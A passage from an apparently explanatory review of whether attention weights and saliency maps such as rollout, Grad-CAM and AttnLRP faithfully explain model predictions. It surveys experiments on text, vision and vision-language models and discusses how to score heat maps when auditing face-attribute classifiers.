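Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that alternative weights are poor evidence on their own. A description of how a model computed its answer can be true even if the model could have computed the same answer another way. In the three-place example, weight can shift between the eyes and the mouth without changing the output, but the products still give the true contributions for each set of weights.

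This defence does not show that the weights work as a map, because the weights in the example are misleading even if nobody changes them. It is also weak against Serrano and Smith. They too altered weights from outside the model, but they applied the same alteration under every ranking, and the attention ranking still performed worse.

The correlation results are harder to interpret. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, recounts an objection from Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among a range of importance measures. Low agreement between attention and gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients measure importance fairly accurately, and Jain and Wallace explicitly declined to assume that they do. Removal tests avoid part of this problem because they check importance rankings against the model's decisions.

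The transfer test shows that the attention weights mark words that are useful for the task, since a different model can use them, but it does not show that the first model relied on those words. Similarly, a lipstick classifier's attention weights might help another network find lips even if the classifier based its decision on eye make-up.

The adversary can even be evidence against attention as an explanation, because it was a complete trained model that predicted accurately while its weights highlighted words from which a word-by-word model predicted badly. Ordinary training seldom produces such a model, but an auditor of a finished classifier may not know how its developer trained it. Tutek and Šnajder point to work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention weight on chosen words while remaining accurate. A developer might similarly be able to hide a classifier's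 reliance on a protected attribute from anyone who looked only at its attention weights.

### Mixing before the attention layer

The gap between recurrent and averaging encoders suggests that much of the problem arises before the attention layer. A recurrent encoder passes information along the sentence, so the hidden state at "was" may also encode that "waste" appeared nearby. The attention weight then applies to information about both words, but a heat map shows it on "was" alone.

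Serrano and Smith compared models that differed only in their encoder. With recurrent encoders, they had to remove many inputs before the decision changed. With convolutional encoders, which mixed each word with two neighbours on either side, the decision changed after far fewer removals. With no encoder, it changed after fewer still, and attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients, or better.

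Tutek and Šnajder found the same cause by calculating the prediction that each hidden state would give alone. In their example from an ordinary recurrent model, the hidden states of nearly all words, even neutral ones, gave almost the same prediction as the full sentence. Reassigning the weights could therefore change little. They then trained models with a penalty that kept each hidden state close to its own word. With the penalty, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered F1 on IMDB by 56.2 points, compared with 10.0 without it, while F1 with the learned weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. The penalty made predictions depend more on the weights, but this does not prove that the words with the most weight determine the prediction.

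The problem seems to get worse with depth. In a preliminary experiment with the ordinary model on IMDB, using equal attention weights lowered performance by 10.0 points with one recurrent layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three.

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) trace the movement directly in a transformer that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. The model computes each option's score at a marker token in front of the option. They misled the model by swapping the names so that they contradicted the descriptions, then copied internal states from a run with the correct names into the run with the swapped ones. Copying the states at the name tokens restored 90% of the lost margin for the correct answer after layer 15, but only 17% after layer 20. Copying the states at the markers restored 4% after layer 12 and 90% after layer 16. Between these layers,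 the information had moved from the names to the markers. An attention weight on a name's position in a late layer is therefore a poor guide to whether the name influenced the answer.

Late ResNet cells also mix information from a wide area, so they are more like recurrent hidden states than Serrano and Smith's narrow convolutions. If the filters have carried information about lip colour into a cell over the cheek, an attention layer might give that cell a large weight because of the lips. The map would then highlight the cheek, even though repainting the cheek would hardly affect the prediction. Grad-CAM on a late layer has the same weakness. In vision transformers, attention rollout is meant to trace the mixing by multiplying the attention matrices together.

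None of the text experiments shows how far information travels in a face classifier, so an auditor has to find that out by changing the pixels.

### What counts as an explanation

Some of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which inputs were responsible for a prediction, so their standard was faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some researchers accept a plausible reconstruction of the decision even if it does not match the real process, while others want insight into only one part of a model. Attention weights do provide that insight, because they show exactly how the layer combined its hidden states.

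If a plausible explanation is enough, finding a second one does not undermine the first, and people should judge whether the explanation is convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that getting the same prediction from diverse weights is a real concern when the aim is to learn what caused the prediction. They also caution anyone hoping to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest.

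An audit needs the stricter standard, because its purpose is to find out whether the classifier really used the mouth.

Attention weights do not always meet the looser standard either. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) compared a recurrent model's weights with the words people highlighted to explain why one sentence follows from another. The weights matched the human choices only roughly, and the model spread weight over many unimportant words. A simple rule that highlighted words with similar meanings in the two sentences matched the human choices better.

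Whether explanations are useful to people is a separate question. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, recruited 180 people without a background in machine learning and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Everyone studied the predictions of a network that classified photographs of birds. One group received no explanations, and each of the others received one type. The participants then predicted when the network would be right or wrong.

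None of the five groups that received what Akula and Zhu call attention-based explanations did significantly better than the group without explanations. Groups that received explanations based on concepts, such as stripes, or on changes that would have altered the answer did significantly better. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants rated the usefulness of the five attention-based methods between 1.5 and 2.1 and the three alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

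Despite its title, the study tested five saliency methods, including CAM and Grad-CAM, rather than attention weights, and its network, VGG-16, has no attention layer. With about 20 people in a group, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the maps had no effect. More importantly, the experiment measured what people learned from the maps, and a faithful map can still be unhelpful to a beginner. The result is a reason not to give the public or a client a heat map without an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the map is correct.

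### Comparing the weights with an intervention

The most direct check is to block part of the computation and see whether the effect matches the attention weight. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers turned to such experiments because they doubted attention displays. These experiments often intervene on attention heads, the parallel attention calculations within a transformer layer, each with its own weights.

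Khan and colleagues made this comparison at two scales. They first blocked the markers' attention to the option names in groups of four layers. Blocking tended to have a larger effect in groups where the names received more weight, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but this is only suggestive because there were just 13 groups and they overlapped. Across the model's 448 individual heads, the correlation between a head's weight on the names and the effect of disabling the head was 0.01, so a picture of the head with the brightest pattern would not have helped identify which head mattered.

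Blocking attention can also have no effect where the weights are large. In the last layer, 32.6% of the markers' attention weight went to the text the question was about. When Khan and colleagues blocked the markers' attention to that text in all 28 layers, accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3%. The text's content must still have reached the answer by another route, perhaps through the two later layers that mix all the tokens before scoring.

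In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied four models that write out their reasoning about a picture. They divided each picture into regions, blocked the model's access to them and measured how much less probable its text became. They then checked how well different methods predicted these effects. The table gives the average rank correlations for one model, Qwen3-VL.

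| Method | Rank correlation with the effect of blocking |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 |
| Attention weights, averaged over all layers and heads | 0.40 |
| Gradient with respect to the pixels | 0.64 |
| AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the attention layers | 0.71 |
| Attention weights, combined by a trained formula | 0.72 |

Random scores should have a correlation near zero, so the absolute figures are hard to interpret, but the differences between methods are still informative. Averaged attention did only slightly better than random scores, even though the researchers blocked regions by cutting off attention to them, which should favour an attention-based measure.

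The last row uses the same attention weights as the second, but Kang and colleagues learned a separate importance for each head instead of averaging the heads equally. They used 2,000 examples in which they had measured the effect of blocking regions. Attention weights therefore do contain information about what matters in an image, but a plain average obscures it. The trained formula had an advantage over the other methods because it had learned to predict the kind of effect that the test measured. An auditor using this approach would first have to block regions and measure the effects, at least on a sample of faces.

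Two smaller results also show a mismatch between weights and influence. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a model whose inputs correspond to numbers. The inputs for 11 and 13 received the most attention, but when the researchers replaced internal states, the input for 31 had the largest effect, despite receiving almost no attention. The input for 13 had the second-largest effect, so the weights were not always wrong, but the input for 11 was not among the ten most influential. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) examines weights that set how much a layer draws on the outputs of earlier parts of the network. One source received between 8.5% and 9.9% of the weight, yet removing it had no detectable effect.

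An attention pattern can also seem to explain an error when nobody has checked whether it appears in correct answers too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied why a language model sometimes uses a word that its instructions forbid. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 89.6% of failures, but also in 92.6% of successes. By contrast, replacing the model's internal states in its late layers changed how likely it was to produce the forbidden word.

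The same comparison is useful in a face audit. Suppose a classifier attends heavily to the eyes in photographs where it wrongly predicts lipstick, and the auditor suspects that eye make-up caused the errors. If the eyes get just as much attention in photographs that the classifier gets right, the attention pattern does not account for the errors, and the auditor needs to alter the eye make-up to find out whether it matters.

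## Reading attention in vision transformers

Most of the experiments on text models used a single attention layer. A vision transformer has a dozen layers or more, each with several sets of attention weights, so an auditor first has to reduce them to one map. There are several ways to do this, and they can produce very different maps for the same face.

### Heads, layers and the class token

The common model ViT-B/16 works with 197 tokens: 196 for the patches and one class token. It has 12 layers, and each layer has 12 attention heads that work side by side. As Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari explain in *There is More to Attention* (2025), a head computes three lists of numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. It scores how well the query of token i matches the key of token j, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into weights:

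A_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q_i is the query, k_j is the key and d is the number of entries in each. The head then gives token i the weighted sum of all the values, as in the attention layers of the text models. One photograph therefore produces 144 tables of 197×197 weights.

A skip connection adds the heads' output to each token's existing content instead of replacing it. A small network then processes each token separately, and a second skip connection adds its result. After the last layer, the model computes every logit from the class token alone.

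### Last-layer attention and rollout

The simplest attention map uses only the last layer. The auditor takes the class token's attention weights on the patches, averages them over the heads, and arranges the resulting 196 numbers in a grid.

The average may be less informative than it seems. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, examined the 16 last-layer heads of a transformer trained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images. They averaged each head's attention map over the ImageNet validation images and found that most heads concentrated on the centre and had similar maps. The face is at the centre of a cropped portrait, so a head that generally attends to the centre would appear to be responding to the face itself.

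Last-layer attention also ignores the earlier layers, in which the patches have already exchanged information. Abnar and Zuidema designed attention rollout to trace that exchange back to the original patches, and introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). Rollout starts with R_0 = I and updates a table R at every layer:

R_L = ½ (A_L + I) · R_(L−1)

A_L is the table of attention weights in layer L, averaged over the heads. I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content. The map is the class token's row of the final R.

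Suppose a two-layer model takes a class token and two patches, a and b, as input. In layer 1, patch a attends only to patch b, while the class token and patch b each attend to themselves. In layer 2, the class token attends only to patch a.

Rollout treats the token for a after layer 1 as half a and half b, because the skip connection keeps the old content. The other two tokens have not changed. In layer 2, the class token keeps half of its own content and takes the other half from the token for a. Patches a and b therefore each get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

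| Map | Class token | Patch a | Patch b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rollout without the skip connections | 0 | 0 | 1 |

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the same calculation as multiplying the weights along each path from a patch to the class token, then adding the products. Here b's only path runs through a, and last-layer attention does not show it.

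The last row of the table shows how much depends on the treatment of skip connections. The factor of ½ is a convention and isn't measured for each model. If the heads add very little to a token, its old content makes up far more than half of the result. Rollout represents skip connections with the identity matrix, so the criticism in *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) that it ignores them is not quite right. But rollout does ignore the small network that processes each token. It also ignores the values, so a patch with a large weight and a value near zero is still counted at its full weight.

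In Abnar and Zuidema's tests on text models, rollout matched gradients and the effect of blanking out words more closely than raw attention did. The comparison was a weak test because, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), raw attention was the only other method in it.

### Class-agnostic and class-specific maps

Last-layer attention maps and rollout maps are class-agnostic because neither is computed from a logit. When one network predicts both Smiling and Eyeglasses, the two logits differ only in the weights that the final layer applies to the class token, after all the attention layers, so a given face gets the same map for both. If the map is brightest around the eyes, an auditor of Eyeglasses would be satisfied and an auditor of Smiling would suspect a shortcut, although neither has learned anything specific to the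 attribute. Training a separate network for each attribute would make the maps differ, but they still wouldn't show whether a bright region counted for or against the attribute.

Gradient-weighted rollout brings the logit in. Before multiplying the layers together, it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen logit s with respect to that weight:

Â = A ⊙ ∂s/∂A + I

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication cell by cell. Suppose the class token gives a weight of 0.5 to the mouth and 0.5 to the eyes. Raising the mouth's weight increases only the Smiling logit, at a rate of 4, and raising the eyes' weight increases only the Eyeglasses logit, at the same rate. The same attention weights then give products for mouth and eyes of (2, 0) for Smiling and (0, 2) for Eyeglasses. Because the gradient depends on the value vectors, it restores much of what a display of weights alone leaves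 out.

Ayyar and colleagues propose a version called RFEM-Class. It follows each head separately through the layers, keeps only entries well above that head's average, and combines the heads at the end. Keeping the heads apart avoids blurring them, but it pairs heads by number, for example the third head of one layer with the third head of the next. This numbering is arbitrary, and each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before passing them on.

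They compared the maps with records of where people looked while identifying the style of Mexican buildings. The average correlation with human gaze was 0.49 for RFEM-Class, 0.46 for an earlier gradient-weighted rollout, 0.41 for plain rollout and 0.39 for Grad-CAM. These differences are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.16. Agreement with gaze measures a map's plausibility, though RFEM-Class also beat plain rollout in their deletion tests.

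Relevance propagation is another way to produce a class-specific map. It passes the chosen logit backwards through the network, dividing it at each step among the numbers that produced it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of AttnLRP, a version for transformers. Where a head multiplies weights by values, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 produce an output with a relevance of 2, each gets 1. The value's share goes to the token that supplied the value. The weight's share goes back through the softmax to the query and the key, so the tokens that determined the attention weight also get credit. The total relevance stays the same at this step, but the designers chose the equal split, much like the ½ in rollout.

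Chefer, Gur and Wolf combine relevance with gradients and remove negative contributions along the way. In an example that *In Transformer We Trust?* reproduces, their map highlights only the dog that matches the chosen class, while rollout and Grad-CAM also highlight a second dog. For yes-or-no attributes, removing negative contributions causes the same problem as the last step of Grad-CAM, and starting from the absolute value of the logit should help here too.

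### Attention sinks and registers

Some bright patches in an attention map are attention sinks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, review more than 200 studies and report that sinks in vision transformers are often patches of plain background. A widely discussed explanation is that softmax makes each head's weights add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing useful to add.

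In 2023 Darcet and colleagues linked the bright patches to tokens with an unusually high norm, which is the length of a token's list of numbers when treated as a vector. They found these tokens in areas that closely resemble their surroundings, and proposed that the model was reusing redundant patches to store information about the whole image. To fix this, they added a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input during training. The model then used the registers for storage instead, and the bright patches disappeared from the attention maps.

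Later work confirmed much of this account and corrected parts of it. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on DINOv2-G, the largest model of its family. They trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position correctly 45.5% of the time from an ordinary token, compared with 7.6% from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were better for identifying the content of the whole image, with 68.3% accuracy against 50.0% for ordinary tokens.

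However, Baxevanakis and colleagues found that bright patches in attention maps are not always high-norm tokens, although Darcet and colleagues had treated the two as the same thing. In DINOv2-L, a somewhat smaller model, a patch could dominate the attention map without having a high norm. High-norm tokens also appeared in several small models, although Darcet and colleagues had associated them with large ones. They behaved differently again in Swin and PVT, which have no class token. In PVT, a high-norm token's position could always be determined from the token itself.

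In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to fewer than ten neurons in layer 6. These neurons consistently had large activations at the affected patches. When the researchers copied those activations to another patch and set them to zero everywhere else, the sink moved to that patch. They could also arrange sinks in a chosen shape, such as a heart.

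They then moved the high norms to an extra token outside the image, which gave a trained model a register without retraining. The attention maps became cleaner, and ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. But when they switched the neurons off instead, accuracy fell by about 20%, so the model depends on the sinks even though their location is arbitrary.

None of these papers tested face attributes. In a portrait, a sink is likely to appear on a plain backdrop and perhaps on smooth skin. A sink on the cheek would be especially misleading in an audit of High_Cheekbones, because the map would look right for a reason unrelated to cheekbones. An auditor can check for this by looking at the same patch in maps from other heads and layers and by measuring its norm, though a normal value doesn't rule out a sink.

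### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

Some sinks affect the model's computation, so ignoring them all would be too simple. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds that look the same in an attention map. A "NOP" sink, named after the computer instruction for "no operation", has a value close to zero, so a head that puts its weight there adds almost nothing to the tokens. A broadcast sink has a value of ordinary size, so the head adds much the same content to many tokens.

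Fesser and colleagues tested the distinction by changing the sinks in trained vision transformers and measuring how much the final-layer patch tokens changed.

| Intervention | NOP sink | Broadcast sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value to zero | Little change | Large change |
| Use a sink's value from another image | Little change | Fairly small change |
| Use the value of an ordinary token | Large change | Large change |
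| Remove the attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The first and last rows seem to conflict for NOP sinks. Removing attention to a sink changes the head's output even if the sink's content is irrelevant, because the weight moves to other tokens, whose values are not zero. The head then adds content it would otherwise have left out, so the weight on a NOP sink works as an off switch. A map that shows this weight as evidence from a background patch is therefore wrong about the patch, even though the weight affects the model's output.

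The second row shows a surprising result for broadcast sinks. Their signal affects later layers, but a signal from a different image works nearly as well, so in the heads tested it was largely the same for every image. This does not contradict the finding that high-norm tokens contain information about the whole picture. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained new classifiers to extract that information, whereas Fesser and colleagues measured what the model's own heads passed on. A broadcast sink therefore influences the computation, but an auditor may learn little from it about why one face got a "yes" and another a "no". The experiment measured changes in patch tokens rather than logits, so the effect on a particular attribute remains unknown.

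Registers do not remove either kind of sink. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, Fesser and colleagues found that the registers had themselves become sinks, mostly NOP sinks and some broadcast sinks. The map over the photograph looks cleaner because the auditor doesn't display the registers. Another remedy is a gate that lets a head switch off its own output. In a newly trained model, it eliminated the detectable NOP sinks but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. A clean map is not in itself evidence that the remaining bright regions drive the prediction.

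### Thirteen methods on eight architectures

Grad-CAM also works on many transformers, with adjustment. The logit in ViT-B/16 depends only on the class token at the last layer's output, so the gradient for every patch token there is zero. Software therefore takes the patch tokens from just before the last layer's attention and arranges them in a grid, like the feature maps of a convolutional network.

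In August 2026 Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, rollout and AttnLRP, on eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the main object. One measure was how often the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside a box around the object. Because the objects were large and central, a random point fell inside the box 61% of the time. A stricter measure was the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell inside the object's exact outline. A random heatmap would score 0.18 on this measure.

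| Network | Grad-CAM, brightest point in box | Grad-CAM, share inside outline | Grad-CAM++, brightest point in box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

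Grad-CAM failed on the two EfficientViT networks, which replace softmax attention with linear attention, which requires less computation. These networks have a final grid of features, but the features vary much less across positions than Swin's, and Grad-CAM's peak often misses the object. Grad-CAM was imprecise even where it scored perfectly. On Swin-B, its peak always fell inside the box, but about half of the map's brightness lay outside the object.

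Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each cell using higher-order derivatives, also failed on ViT-B/16. Its formula divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when every token attends to every other, so tiny changes in the image can greatly change the map. On MaxViT-S, it produced no usable map for 78 of 100 images. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on the stricter measure for five of the eight networks, but was very unstable on Swin-B.

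Rollout and AttnLRP could run only on ViT-B/16. Rollout needs a class token that attends to all the patches, which the other six transformers lack, and AttnLRP had no rules for their kinds of attention. On ViT-B/16, the brightest point of AttnLRP's map was in the box for 83% of images, compared with 64% for Rollout, which is barely above chance. Rollout was also the most stable method on that network, but its map was nearly flat, so little in it could change.

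The ranking of methods on one network only weakly predicted their ranking on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that worked on a ResNet will work on a transformer. Results also depend on the software. Grad-CAM's measured instability on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues ran it with a second implementation.

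The benchmark is better at exposing failures than at measuring faithfulness. A map that misses the object is suspect if the network classifies the object correctly, though the network could be using the background. A map that covers the object may still highlight the wrong part, and an audit of lipstick or eyeglasses has to identify the part the network used. Nishankar and colleagues also tested faithfulness directly by altering small sets of pixels and checking whether the prediction changed most where the map was brightest. Every method scored close to zero, between −0.07 and 0.09, so the test couldn't separate good maps from bad ones.

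For a face classifier built on ViT-B/16, these results support using Grad-CAM or AttnLRP rather than rollout. Both are class-specific and take well under a tenth of a second per image. For a network with linear attention, occlusion, which hides parts of the image and measures the effect, is a safer starting point. It placed its brightest point in the box for 96% and 88% of images on the two EfficientViT networks, but averaged 11 seconds per image.

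### Models that take images and text

General models that accept both images and text can also classify face attributes, as Qwen2-VL did for blond hair. Their attention maps usually show how much attention each part of the image receives from the words of the question. The map can therefore differ between "Is this person smiling?" and "Is this person wearing glasses?", whereas a single class token gives the same map for both. The map still depends on the question rather than the answer, so it doesn't separate evidence for "yes" from evidence for "no".

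Attention sinks are a serious problem in these maps. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten such models on questions about small details in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the average attention for an image token. In seven of the ten models, sinks took between about a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image.

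They found that the keys of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the key of a text sink that the language model already had. To remove a visual sink, they edited its key to take away this resemblance and left its value unchanged. In four models whose layers all attend to the full input, the attention these sinks had received then went mostly to the text sink instead of the object. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

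Before the edit, the most-attended image token in these four models was never on the object the question was about. Afterwards, it was there in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The object stood out because the sinks were gone, not because it had gained attention. This is strong evidence that the brightest spot in the original map was irrelevant to the answer. In the layer where the sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output, because their values were small.

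Gemma-4, a family of Google models, was an exception. Most of its layers attend only to nearby tokens, so the question's tokens often cannot attend to the text sink, and image tokens act as sinks instead. These sinks have values of ordinary size. Editing them noticeably changed the model's output in some versions and did not clean up the map. An auditor therefore cannot assume that removing sinks is harmless without checking the model's answers.

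Zhang and colleagues also used the maps to choose a part of the photograph to enlarge and show to the model again. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the enlarged part missed the object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the cleaned one. The cleaned map is therefore better at finding the object, but that is not quite the same as showing what produced the first answer.

Kang and colleagues took a different approach to the same difficulty. Instead of removing sinks, their trained formula weights the heads unequally:

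predicted effect of region k = Σ_h w_h · a_h,k

Here a_h,k is head h's average attention to region k, and w_h is a learned number for that head. The sum runs over every head in every layer. A head whose attention has little to do with the answer can have a w_h near zero. To learn these numbers, the researchers blocked 32 random combinations of regions for each training example and measured the results.

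Blocking the five regions that the formula ranked highest reduced the log-probability of Qwen3-VL's text by 1.00 on average, compared with 0.29 for the five regions with the most average attention. The formula was also about a hundred times faster than AttnLRP, but its accuracy depended on the training examples. When Kang and colleagues trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on documents, its rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.54, compared with 0.70 after training on documents and 0.42 for average attention. They trained it only on examples that the model had answered correctly, and its predictions became less accurate during reasoning that led to a wrong answer, which is often what an auditor wants to explain.

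## Scoring a map against the regions a person would expect

Once an auditor has a class-specific map for every test photograph, they can use region masks to turn the maps into numbers. The arithmetic is fairly easy, but choosing what to compare a map with is harder, because almost any bright region looks reasonable to someone who has already seen it. If the map for Smiling highlights the eyes, the auditor may recall that a broad smile narrows them. If it highlights the forehead, the auditor may explain it by raised eyebrows. The auditor should therefore write down the expected regions before looking at any maps, since an expectation that can be revised afterward can be made to fit any map.

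### What to write down

The auditor should first record the exact question the map is meant to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that "Why husky?" and "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" call for different maps. Fur texture may separate the two breeds without explaining why the picture shows a dog and not a cat. For "Why Goatee?", a person would probably expect the map to highlight the whole area around the mouth and chin, but for "Why Goatee and not Mustache?", only the chin. The auditor can use Grad-CAM for the second question by applying it to the difference between the two logits.

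The record should also explain why evidence from other regions would be a problem. Writing only "mouth" next to Wearing_Lipstick doesn't explain what would be wrong with using the eyes. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that researchers use four criteria to decide whether a correlation is spurious: whether the feature is relevant to the task, whether it still works on new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it causes harm. One of their examples is a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token that technicians place on patients before an X-ray. The token fails all four criteria, but a facial feature may fail only one or two.

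Finally, the auditor should fix the layer, the score and any threshold in advance, since each of these can change the result.

### Clear regions, disputed regions and none

The choice of mask matters even for Eyeglasses, where the expected region is clearly the glasses themselves. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about Eyeglasses on just three photographs, and in all three the person had pushed the glasses up onto their head. A mask of the eyes would miss the glasses in those photographs.

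The mouth is the obvious region for Smiling, but smiling also lifts the cheeks and changes the area around the eyes, so the choice is open to dispute. The auditor can score the map against both the mouth alone and a wider region that includes the cheeks and the area around the eyes, and report whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

The attributes Male and Attractive have no expected region. Wu and colleagues' counts show that whether an attribute has an expected region is separate from whether people agree on its label.

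| Attribute | Expected region | Images out of 1,000 on which two people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Glasses | 3 |
| Pointy_Nose | Nose | 490 |
| Smiling | Mouth, possibly cheeks and eyes | 141 |
| Male | None | 23 |
| Attractive | None | 377 |

People nearly always agree on whether a face fits the label Male, although no single part of the face decides it. For Pointy_Nose, the relevant region is obvious, but the two annotators agreed on the label about as often as chance would predict. A map that highlights the nose would score well for this attribute even if the classifier had learned nothing consistent about pointedness.

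Some attributes have an expected region but no mask for it. CelebAMask-HQ has 19 classes but none for cheeks or chin, which are both part of the skin class. Serianni and colleagues left out the skin mask because it covers too much of the face to be informative. An audit of High_Cheekbones or Double_Chin therefore needs an extra outline of the cheeks or chin. For Male or Attractive, a region score can show where the map is bright, but the auditor has no basis for judging whether the result is right.

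### The pointing game and ordinary overlap

The simplest score is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced for photographs of everyday scenes. It takes the brightest point of each map and counts a hit if the point lies in the expected region:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

The pointing game needs no threshold, but it uses only the map's highest point. Zhang and colleagues also enlarged every region by 15 pixels on each side, to be fair to methods whose maps had only seven cells along the shorter side. That margin is generous for a face, since a mouth 60 pixels wide and 25 high would grow to 90 by 55, more than three times its area.

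A useful comparison is a baseline that always points at the centre of the picture. It scored 69.5% on the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, where objects are often large, and 27.7% on COCO, where scenes are more crowded. With one of the networks, a real method scored 68.1% on PASCAL VOC 2007, which is worse than the baseline that ignores the picture. In a cropped portrait, the centre is usually close to the nose, so always pointing there would give an almost perfect score for Big_Nose and a very poor one for Blond_Hair.

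Ordinary intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap instead. The auditor turns the map into a yes-or-no outline by keeping only the cells above a threshold, then computes

IoU = cells in both the outline and the mask / cells in either

The IoU depends on the threshold. Suppose a map has four cells with the values (0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the expected region is the first cell. With a threshold at half of the maximum, only the first cell remains and the IoU is 1. At 0.3 of the maximum, the second cell also remains and the IoU falls to 0.5. At 0.1 of the maximum, all four cells remain and the IoU is 0.25. *FAME* (2026), which tests a map method on object and face recognition, reports IoU at three thresholds for this reason. It also notes a deeper problem, which is that not every part of an object matters for classifying it. A classifier might recognise lipstick from the lower lip alone,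 but the map would get a lower IoU for leaving out the upper lip.

The map's resolution limits both scores. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, estimate the number of cells that a region occupies as

n = f · H · W

where f is the share of the picture that the region covers, and H and W are the height and width of the grid. They argue that a region should span about two cells in each direction, or four in total. A smaller one can fall between the centres of the cells, and then no method can place its brightest point inside it. If a mouth covers 3% of the photograph, it occupies about 1.5 cells of a 7×7 grid and 7.7 cells of a 16×16 grid. On the coarser grid, its score depends partly on how the face happens to line up with the cells.

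Their experiments on brain scans and everyday photographs fit this estimate. Adding a map from a finer layer improved the pointing game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. The benefit disappeared at an object size somewhere between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

### The share of the map inside a region

An auditor can score a map without a threshold by adding up its values inside the expected region and dividing by the total. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography* (2026) uses this method to calculate the share of the map that falls on the skin and nose, for a network that estimates a person's pulse from video of their face. The study treats the score as a measure of anatomical plausibility and tests faithfulness separately.

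Larger regions tend to contain a larger share of any map, so Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues divide the share by f and call the result lift. A map with the same value in every cell has a lift of 1 for every region. In the four-cell example, the first cell holds 0.6 of the map and covers a quarter of the picture, so its lift is 0.6 / 0.25 = 2.4.

Ayyar and colleagues argue that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria because maps are meant for people to interpret. That may be sensible when choosing a display that users can read easily, but in an audit it would favour whichever method highlighted the lips most often, even on classifiers that ignore them.

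### FaceX's average for each region

*FaceX* scores every region of the face instead of only the expected one. Sarridis and colleagues use the 19 regions of CelebAMask-HQ, counting left and right eyes, eyebrows and ears separately and including the clothing and background. For photograph i and region r, they compute

IoR(i, r) = Σ G_i · M_i,r / Σ M_i,r

G_i is the Grad-CAM map, scaled to between 0 and 1. M_i,r is the mask, which is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and the sums run over all pixels. The result, called Intersection over Region, is the average value of the map inside the region. It is then averaged over all photographs that contain the region, and the 19 resulting averages are used to colour a diagram of a face.

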